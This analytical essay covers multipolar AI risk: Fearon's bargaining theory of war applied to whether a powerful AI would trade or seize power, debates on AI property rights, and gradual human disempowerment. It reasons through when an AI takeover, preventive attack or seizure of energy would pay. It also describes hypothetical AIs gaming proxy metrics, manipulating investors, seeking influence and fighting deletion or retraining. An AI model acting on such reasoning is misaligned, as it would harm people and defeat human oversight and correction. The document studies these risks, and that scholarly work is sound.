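In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might propose designs for a bridge, others would look for faults, and people would choose between the results. He thought even AI research could work this way, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. He also thought developers could make it difficult for the services to collude by giving them different training, different information and competing roles.

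Today's agents only partly fit Drexler's description. Z.ai's use of one agent to write exercises and another to check them comes close. The pricing agents also did at first, since each call to the model was a separate computation and the agents had to leave themselves notes. But Fish and colleagues observe that memory has since become a standard part of such agents, and OpenAI's agents now complete some research tasks that would take a person several hours.

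The bigger difference is that developers sell general models, so the service that proposes a design and the service that checks it may be the same model with different instructions. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because the judges and the models they graded shared some wrong answers.

Drexler's advice to keep services different has held up better. Bichler and colleagues got lower prices by limiting what the agents saw. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with an older kind of pricing algorithm kept prices within 2% to 8% of the competitive level, whereas pairing two sizes of language model had almost no effect. A firm that wants an independent check on its AI therefore needs a checker that works differently, and a second model from another vendor may not be enough.

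## Whether the strong gain more by trading than by seizing

An actor that could defeat everyone else might still prefer to trade with them. Barnett makes this argument about AI systems, though it applies equally to companies and states. A powerful AI could try to take over the world and steal everyone's property, or it could get very rich through lawful trade and buy whatever it wanted. War wastes resources, and the attacker might lose. Barnett adds that an AI that could easily beat us would gain little by doing so, because we would be no threat to its power.

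### The puzzle of war

A well-developed theory supports this argument. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that war always brings losses. If both sides know roughly how a war would go, they could divide the stakes accordingly and avoid those losses.

Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. The war would cost A and B the fractions c_A and c_B of the stakes. On average, fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both therefore prefer a peaceful deal that gives A a share x if

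p − c_A < x < p + c_B

In one of Fearon's examples, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the money. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Deals that both sides prefer to war always exist if war is damaging, the stakes are divisible and neither side likes gambling. But these deals can be very bad for the weaker side. If A would win 95% of the time and war would do each side damage worth 5% of the stakes, B can get at most 10% of the stakes from a deal and might get almost nothing. So an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could dictate terms to everyone else without fighting.

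### A worked example

Suppose one actor has 90% of the world's resources. It would have a 95% chance of winning a war against everyone else, but the war would destroy a tenth of everything. If it fights, it can expect to end up with 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of today's resources. If it keeps the peace, it has 90%, so it should not fight even though it would very likely win.

| Situation | Value of war | Value of peace |
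|---|---|---|
| The actor keeps its 90% share | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| Its share will soon fall to 50% | 0.855 | 0.50 |
| Nearly all the resources are in space | about 0.95 | 0.90 |

War is the better choice in the second case because the actor is comparing victory now with a much smaller share later. Any lasting fall in its share below 85.5% would lead to the same choice. If the fall comes later, the actor also has to count the time before it, but peace is better only if nearly nine tenths of what the actor cares about comes before its share drops to 50%.

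In the third case, a war on Earth would destroy almost none of what the winner would gain. One of Barnett's critics gave the example of an AI that could build vast solar collectors around the sun. Even if a war set the AI back 50 years, the critic argued, the loss would be trivial compared with what it stood to gain.

The weaker side could still try to secure peace by giving up half of its 10%. But since war now wastes almost no resources, hardly any deal is better than war for both sides. Caution would make peace slightly more attractive to the actor. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, it values war at 0.950 and peace at 0.949, which is practically a tie. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible wouldn't be cautious in this way.

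### Why rational parties still fight

One reason is that each side has secrets about its own strength. Before their war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more than Russia about both armies. It couldn't correct Russia's estimate by announcing what it knew, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and revealing the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. If both players in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy both. AI developers sometimes keep their best models private for months, so a rival could easily underestimate them as Russia underestimated Japan.

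Rivals may also fight because some stakes are hard to divide, such as which prince takes a throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because the parties can usually pay each other, trade favours or draw lots. Control of a single dominant AI might be a modern example. The rivals could draw lots for it, but the loser would have to accept the result, so the problem is partly one of trust.

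Promises that nobody can enforce are the most important reason here. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whoever strikes first in the $100 example wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55, and no division of $100 gives both players that much. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. Hacking tools that could disable a rival's defences before it reacted would create the same problem. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself, but it makes other disputes harder to settle.

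The falling share in the worked example leads to what he calls preventive war. The rising side would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise later. So the declining side attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". In his model, the rising side makes a demand in each period, and the other side accepts it or fights. If the rising side's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on, the declining side attacks when

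δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here δ is the value of the next period relative to this one, and c is the declining side's cost of war, measured in units of what the whole prize is worth for one period. With δ at 0.9, holding the prize forever is worth ten periods. If war costs a tenth of that, c is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.01. A rise in the weaker side's chance of winning from 5% to 7% is then enough to cause a war.

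The threshold is this low partly because the rising side makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, so it would keep all the gains from avoiding war. More equal bargaining would make peace easier. The rising side can also give away some sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals make matching gains in territory. An AI leader could similarly share its models or chips, though it would lose part of its lead.

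### A temporary edge

The best reply to Barnett is an argument of this kind. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that humans hold most of the wealth and political power. An AI with its own goals that gained a big edge over us might expect to lose it soon, because people could use powerful AI to work out how to make later systems obey. It would then have to act quickly. Another commenter added that an AI might face the same pressure even if nobody learned to control its successors, since their values might differ from its own.

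Barnett rejected the idea of one united group of disobedient AIs facing humans and their obedient AIs. But he agreed that a sudden shift in power was a real problem, and thought it a much better reason to fear a violent takeover than the others he had been given. He proposed institutions that can adapt, because AIs that see no way to improve an unfair deal may attempt a coup, whereas AIs with legal rights could campaign for more.

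Finnveden doubted that institutions could adapt within a few years. If AIs could own property but not vote, and soon owned over 95% of all capital, governments might well tax or seize that capital. Giving the AIs a real say in politics might mean abandoning "one person, one vote", which would be more like an abrupt renegotiation than a smooth change. Barnett was somewhat more optimistic about existing institutions but had no specific answer ready.

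The critic who raised the space example also questioned whether humans would be harmless. As long as people can build new AIs with different goals, they indirectly threaten any AI in power. That gives such an AI a reason to take away our chips and data centres, though not necessarily to kill anyone.

The same critic asked who would have the weapons in Barnett's system of trade and law. People with weapons have often seized the property of people without them, or taxed it heavily. Asked a similar question about colonialism, Barnett replied that it was more like war between separate societies with different laws, whereas AIs would develop inside our legal system. He also thought that colonizing Africa probably hadn't been very profitable for Europeans. If he's right, that is little reassurance, because they colonized it anyway. One likely reason, which Fearon considers important but leaves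 out of his theory, is that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while other people suffer the losses.

Even a fairly stable legal system might not protect people for long if AI sped up historical change. If owners had a 1% chance of losing everything each year, about 61% would still have their property after 50 years, compared with about 0.5% if the yearly chance were 10%. Barnett recalled data suggesting that wars hadn't become more frequent as economic growth sped up. One commenter replied that past growth hadn't made anyone think faster, whereas AI might speed up thinking a thousandfold. The historical record is therefore weak evidence either way.

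### What comparative advantage guarantees

Trade can keep the peace only while each side has something to offer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people could keep selling their work to AIs even after AIs did every job better. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays Betty, an accountant who works more slowly than she does, $300 to do it. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less by doing them.

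AIs can copy themselves, so they would probably be short of chips or energy rather than time. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work. Employing people wouldn't use up chips, because people don't need them to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would want to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

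They suggest that a very capable AI might solve its energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors. That seems plausible, but such an AI could presumably build plenty of chip factories too. It would then have less reason to hire anyone.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 and lets an AI do ten hours of human work. Nobody would pay a person more than 20 cents an hour for that work. Both sides would still gain from trading, but the worker couldn't live on the wage, especially if AI companies were bidding up the price of land and energy. If the chip-hour cost $200, the maximum wage would be $20 an hour. Human wages could therefore be high or low, depending on how scarce chips are and how much work AIs can do with them.

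The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with working alone and assumes that both sides keep what they own, so it doesn't rule out theft. Suppose a person's work is worth $1,000 a year to an AI, while the land and energy that keep that person alive are worth $5,000. The AI gains by hiring the person, but it gains more by taking the land and energy if nobody can stop it.

### Property and contract rights for AI

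Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to use the law to make peace more valuable. An AI is currently its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain one with the wrong goals. The AI may then have little to lose by fighting back. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a Prisoner's Dilemma between humans and AIs. Each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

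"AI Rights for Human Safety" argues that giving AIs a right not to be switched off probably wouldn't keep humans and AIs from attacking each other. The right would hurt humans about as much as it helped AIs, so humans might later withdraw it. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because there might be no courts left to enforce it after one side broke it.

One proposal is to give AIs some of the rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then agree to invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. In a model of this proposal, each trade earns both sides 3 points. If peace lasts for 1,667 trades, each side earns more than the 5,000 points it would get from a successful surprise attack.

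This result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein write that if the parties valued the future less, they would generally need more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. An AI that expected its owner to replace it after 1,000 trades would also get at most 3,000. So the model doesn't solve Finnveden's problem of an AI with a temporary edge.

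The model also leaves out what the winner does after a war. An AI that had seized everything could use it to produce more, so 5,000 may greatly understate the value of winning. For trade to be the better choice, it would have to be worth more than all that future production, which is unlikely if people can do little that the AI couldn't do itself.

Even when both sides would gain more from peace, each should attack if it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 points, an AI should choose it only if it is at least 99.9% sure that humans won't attack. At 10,000 points, it needs to be only about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs rights early, while they are still easy to control. Humans would be sacrificing the chance to exploit them, which would make the promise of peace more believable.

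One objection is that AIs might use their rights to get rich, become much stronger and then attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights matter mainly for AIs that are already dangerous but not yet unbeatable. In their model, such AIs would attack anyway if they had no rights, so the worst that rights can do is delay the war and make it more destructive. But they chose the payoffs that make war the default, and they acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. If humans and AIs would have stayed at peace without these rights, granting them could create a new danger.

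Under this proposal, AIs' rights would also come with duties. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and it could require them to disclose what they were doing. An AI with property would have something to lose if it broke these rules. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would make victory less valuable to the AIs.

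Paying AIs in computing power is a weak point in the plan, because each payment would make them better able to bargain or fight. Fearon discusses a similar case, land that makes its owner stronger, such as the small islands that Finland refused to give the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because Finland expected further demands. As humans became relatively weaker, they would have a reason to cancel the arrangement while they still could, and the AIs could foresee this and attack first.

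There is some evidence that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these people had fairly similar abilities, and AIs and humans might not. The paper also gives a counterexample from Portugal, where the Inquisition singled out rich Jewish merchants because it could extort their wealth. The Inquisition profited even though this badly damaged Portuguese trade.

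AIs could face the same danger from human governments. Salib and Goldstein think AIs might not need votes to keep their property safe, since few countries tax foreign companies or immigrants so heavily that their rights become worthless. But in Finnveden's example, AIs might own nearly all of a country's capital, which foreign companies usually don't.

Smaller deals might be easier to arrange. In a separate online discussion, one participant argued that humans can make more believable promises than a rebellious AI, because humans can use courts that they intend to keep, while the rebel has to lie and break the law. An AI that cared less and less about each extra dollar might accept a modest payment to expose another AI's plot. Another participant replied that the chance of humans offering AIs a large share of all future resources was below 50%, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. A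 few people could offer an AI money without anyone else's agreement, but they would struggle to give it legal rights that a later government wouldn't take away.

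## How humans could lose power even if no one actor wins

People could lose nearly all their influence while keeping their property and living under working laws. In gradual disempowerment, firms, voters and governments hand one task after another to AI because each handover makes sense at the time, and eventually people can no longer change society's direction. This doesn't require a war, a coup or a broken contract. Competition is the main protection against a single winner, but it doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment and may speed it up.

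### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano described one way humans could lose power without any one actor winning in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought AI would probably not go wrong through one powerful system suddenly overpowering everyone. He starts from the fact that trial and error works well only for goals people can measure quickly. An AI can test thousands of messages to find out which one gets Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to find out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants.

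People therefore give AI systems measurable substitutes for what they care about, such as profits or the number of reported crimes. These substitutes work for a while. Then the systems start suppressing complaints as an easy way to reduce reported crime. When investors try to do something useful with their profits, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. At first people notice such failures and improve the measures. Eventually the economy becomes too complicated for them to do this without AI, and the AI they use for it also pursues a measurable substitute.

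A country could refuse to go along, but Christiano expected it to fall behind economically and militarily. He also expected real disagreement about whether anything was wrong, because people would be getting richer.

His second worry was that training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would perform well, since being useful is a good way to gain influence, and they would behave as long as people could still recover from a mass failure of automation. Once people could no longer recover, a war or a large cyberattack might set off a chain of failures, or generals might find that their automated army did not follow an order.

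Christiano described what happens if developers fail to make AI that tries to do what its users want. He noted that this story assumes AI is used fairly broadly, which becomes less likely the faster AI improves. His story therefore fits the multipolar forecast much better than the forecast of one runaway project.

### Firms that trade with each other

The AI researcher Andrew Critch put more of the blame on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagined a "production web" that develops roughly like this:

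1. Several technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind.
2. Heavily automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing find it faster to deal with each other than with firms run by people. Within a few years they replace nearly all their staff, with generous retirement packages.
3. These firms sell people excellent goods at very low prices. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and courts find it hard to identify any harm to consumers.
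4. Countries with loose rules attract the firms and boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.
5. By the time people agree that the firms are working against them, they depend on those firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms gradually use up farmland, clean water and other things that people need and machines don't.

Critch told the story three ways. In one version managers lose their jobs first, in another engineers do, and in the third the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. All three end the same way because competition rewards whichever firm automates next. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who is in front. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore achieve little. He recommended reducing the competitive pressure as well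 as giving the AI systems better goals.

One critic asked why a company would maximise production if its AI served its shareholders, who need clean water as much as anyone. Part of the answer is that each firm's owners get all the profit from its production but suffer only a little of the damage from its pollution, so every firm can serve its owners while all the owners end up worse off. But owners with very capable AI should also be better at negotiating limits on pollution. Critch's story requires those negotiations to fail too, so human extinction at the end is much less convincing than the loss of oversight in the middle.

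Reducing competition would require someone to enforce limits on it, and a body that could restrain every automated firm in the world might itself come close to having a decisive strategic advantage. An agreement among AI developers to slow down carries the same risk.

### Why institutions have served people

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors coined the term "gradual disempowerment." *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), their paper, argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests partly because they couldn't function without people. Governments needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and companies needed workers and customers. Even selfish rulers therefore had a reason to build schools, and even greedy employers had to pay enough to keep skilled staff.

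In the paper's account, AI removes this reason by becoming a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another. Whoever keeps using people is then at a competitive disadvantage. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its developer intended, so the paper concludes that making individual systems obedient isn't enough to prevent it. It also says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

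When people lose influence over the economy, government or culture, they also lose influence over the other two. Suppose AI does most paid work. Workers can't apply pressure by striking, and the government gets most of its money from taxing AI companies. It therefore has less reason to listen to citizens and more reason to give those companies the rules they want, which speeds up automation. AI also produces much of what people read and watch, so those who control it can influence what people believe. That makes it even harder for people to organise and change the rules.

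*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on economic incentives. In its scenario, large firms first stop hiring juniors and then replace people at higher and higher levels. A firm that refuses loses to competitors that don't. Once AI produces most income, the state and employers no longer get a return from educating people or keeping them healthy. A state that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might fall behind states that didn't.

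They compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be worse governed. They suggest looking at where governments get their money as a rough test of whether the curse is taking hold. Company taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

The incentive doesn't determine the outcome, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway did best. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and it had been a stable democracy with little corruption long before it found oil.

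Drago and Laine cite research showing that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. That is a good reason for hope, because today's rich democracies would enter an automated economy looking more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. But oil never replaced soldiers, police or civil servants. Drago and Laine attribute Oman's generosity toward its citizens partly to its rulers' fear of revolt, and a government with automated police would have much less to fear. They still don't think this kind of political damage is inevitable with AI, and they want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

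Early signs of the first step are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they saw no widespread displacement. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, while Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring.

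### Keeping the shares

One reply is that people don't need jobs to have power, because they would still own the companies and the land, and still vote. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, even a small shareholder could be rich.

But shareholders who spend much of their income can get richer every year while owning less and less of the economy. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and automated funds own the other 10%. The funds might be trusts, foundations or companies that AI manages and that pay out very little. Everyone earns a 30% return, with growth compounding continuously. People reinvest 60% of their income and the funds reinvest 95%, so their wealth grows at 18% and 28.5% a year. After 30 years, the ratio of people's wealth to the funds' wealth is

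9 × e^((0.18 − 0.285) × 30) ≈ 0.39

which leaves people with about 28% of the total. They lose their majority after 21 years. The result depends heavily on how much they spend:

| Share of income people reinvest | Their share of wealth after 30 years | Growth in their own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 221-fold |
| 80% | 70% | about 1,340-fold |
| 90% | 85% | about 3,300-fold |
| 95% | 90% | about 5,170-fold |

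Even in the first row, people are very rich by today's standards, but they lose the ability to outbid or outvote the funds when their goals differ. The example also depends on high returns. At a 5% return, people who reinvested 60% would still own 84% after 30 years.

Funds like these wouldn't need any new legal rights. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, so a foundation earning a 30% return could obey the rule and still reinvest about 83% of its income. Most such funds would have human beneficiaries, at least on paper, but beneficiaries who can't direct or withdraw the money have very little power over it, even if they receive income from it.

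### Capital without labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. When the rich bought more hammers, there weren't enough workers to use them, so each hammer earned less and each worker earned more. This kept capital's share of income between about 20% and 40% in rich countries.

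If robots can use the hammers, that correction disappears. Nearly all income would go to whoever owned capital, and people own very unequal amounts of it. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and apparently over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Because people save at different rates, inequality could keep growing.

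Only some humans have shares to keep. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, even indirectly through funds. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%.

Owning land gives ordinary people only limited help. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mainly their own homes. Most of a home's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and neither is much use to a robot factory. The price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, though Trammell and Patel expect this share to rise enormously if solar panels and factories eventually cover the planet, which would benefit landowners who hadn't already sold.

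Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under one of two extreme assumptions. Either machines replace people perfectly in every task, or capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. The second requires capital's return, after wear and tear, to stay above what savers demand, perhaps 3% to 5% a year. Rapid progress lowers that return by making old equipment obsolete. If a chip earns 40% of its price each year but loses 37% of its value because better chips come out, the investor is left with 3% and may prefer to spend the money. Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and then stop.

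This is a good reply to the prediction that workers will get nothing. It also weakens the argument that humans could lose power, because an economy that paid 30% of its income to workers would still need them for something. But 30% is half of labour's share today, which is about 60%, so governments would depend on workers much less. Albrecht also deliberately sets aside the question of who owns the capital.

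Customers have even less leverage than workers. Firms need buyers, but those buyers don't have to be the general public. Drago and Laine expect firms to sell to each other and to very rich people with expensive projects, such as settling Mars. In June 2026, Patel discussed with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas why a collapse in demand is unlikely.

### What votes can do

Trammell and Patel want a steep tax on capital, and they think automation would make redistribution easier in one respect, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. But capital can move between countries. If one country raised its tax and investors put all their new money elsewhere, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. They therefore think the tax would need strong international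 coordination, and that countries would find this harder to achieve just when they needed it most.

Albrecht objects that taxing capital too early would hurt the people it is meant to help, because the tax would reduce investment, which lowers wages while workers still use machines. A tax that makes sense after full automation might therefore be a mistake in the decades before it. But if governments wait until then, voters might already have lost their influence.

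The most important question here is whether votes would still give people power. A common theory is that democracy spread because industry made large numbers of workers economically powerful, which implies that democracy could disappear once they no longer are. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They point out that people can also get power from being able to cause damage, and that AI may spread this ability widely. They compare the problem to physical fitness. People used to get exercise from work, and they started going to the gym when work became less physical.

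The gym comparison is helpful up to a point, because societies can deliberately maintain things that used to arise without effort. But people exercising at a gym have no opponent, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a robot army could make revolutions much easier to suppress. It would also be very difficult to keep an ability to cause damage large enough to make a government listen but small enough not to endanger everyone.

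### Advisers, warnings and time

Aligned AI could help people notice the problem and act on it. An honest AI adviser would tell Christiano's investors that their money was achieving nothing, and it could explain to voters what a complicated law would do. This objection seriously weakens Christiano's story, which depends on AI systems misleading people. It weakens Drago and Laine's much less, because everyone in their story may understand what is happening and still have a reason to continue.

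*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that citizens could lose influence once their work had no economic value. But it argues there is little reason to expect the heads of governments and AI companies to lose power too, as long as their AI did what they wanted. The result would be rule by a small number of owners, executives and officials. For most people that might not be much better than rule by machines, but the difference matters for predicting what happens next, because a small group of people who know they are in charge can change course, give power back or fight each other for it.

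Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI that represents their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* responds that states and corporations would get AI as well. In its example, individuals start with 60% of the world's influence, and corporations and states with 20% each. If AI made individuals three times as effective at getting what they want, but made corporations and states ten times as effective, the individuals' share would fall to about 31%. If AI helped everyone equally, the shares would stay the same. Personal AI therefore helps only to the extent that it keeps up with the AI of large organisations, which can usually afford more computing power.

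Optimists also expect owners and politicians to stay aware of what their AI systems are doing and to step in if the results are obviously bad. One of Barnett's critics cited climate change as a reason to doubt that people would pull back in time. A more recent reason is that the heads of several leading AI developers publicly agreed in September 2026 that the industry should slow down, yet their companies released stronger models that same autumn. Two months is too short to show that warnings are useless, and governments have solved some shared problems, but people who each understand a danger may still fail to act together.

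Gradual harm should leave more time to respond than a sudden takeover would. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This criticism is reasonable, because millions of unemployed voters might well elect a government that restricted AI, and they would still have real influence in the early stages, when most institutions needed them.

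Faster growth shortens those stages. In the reinvestment example, where the return is 30% a year, people have 21 years before they lose their majority, which is enough time for several elections and a good deal of trial and error. If the return were 100% a year, they would have a little over six years. A process with no single decisive step can therefore still finish before a parliament agrees on a tax.

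### Who should make the decisions

Some supporters of fast automation would oppose a violent takeover but accept a peaceful one in which people willingly hand over control through legal agreements. They expect an automated economy to be rich enough to support everyone through dividends, welfare and jobs in which customers prefer a human. People could live comfortably this way, but they would have no way to enforce the arrangement if whoever was in charge later changed the terms.

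In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly over whether people should willingly cede control to AI, as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, the Axios report said some people inside Anthropic believed that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

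Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Amodei accused rival leaders of offering slogans and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. None of these leaders publicly defended letting AI govern.

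They disagreed more about where to draw the line. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei opposes handing government to AI but thinks it is often clearly desirable to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job losses and keep AI from developing more powerful systems on its own.

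Governing is different from doing tasks, but the theory of gradual disempowerment describes how delegating tasks to AI could cause people to lose control of governing too. A minister might let AI draft a law, predict its effects, answer the public's objections and recommend a vote. The minister still makes the decision, but may no longer understand it well enough to make a different one. A rule requiring human approval of every important decision would help only if the person approving it had the time and knowledge to refuse.

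Anthropic already faces a small version of this problem. Its AI wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, and its engineers increasingly direct and review that work instead of writing code themselves. They remain in charge as long as they can check what the AI produces. If checking became much slower than writing, a company that kept checking carefully could fall behind one that didn't.
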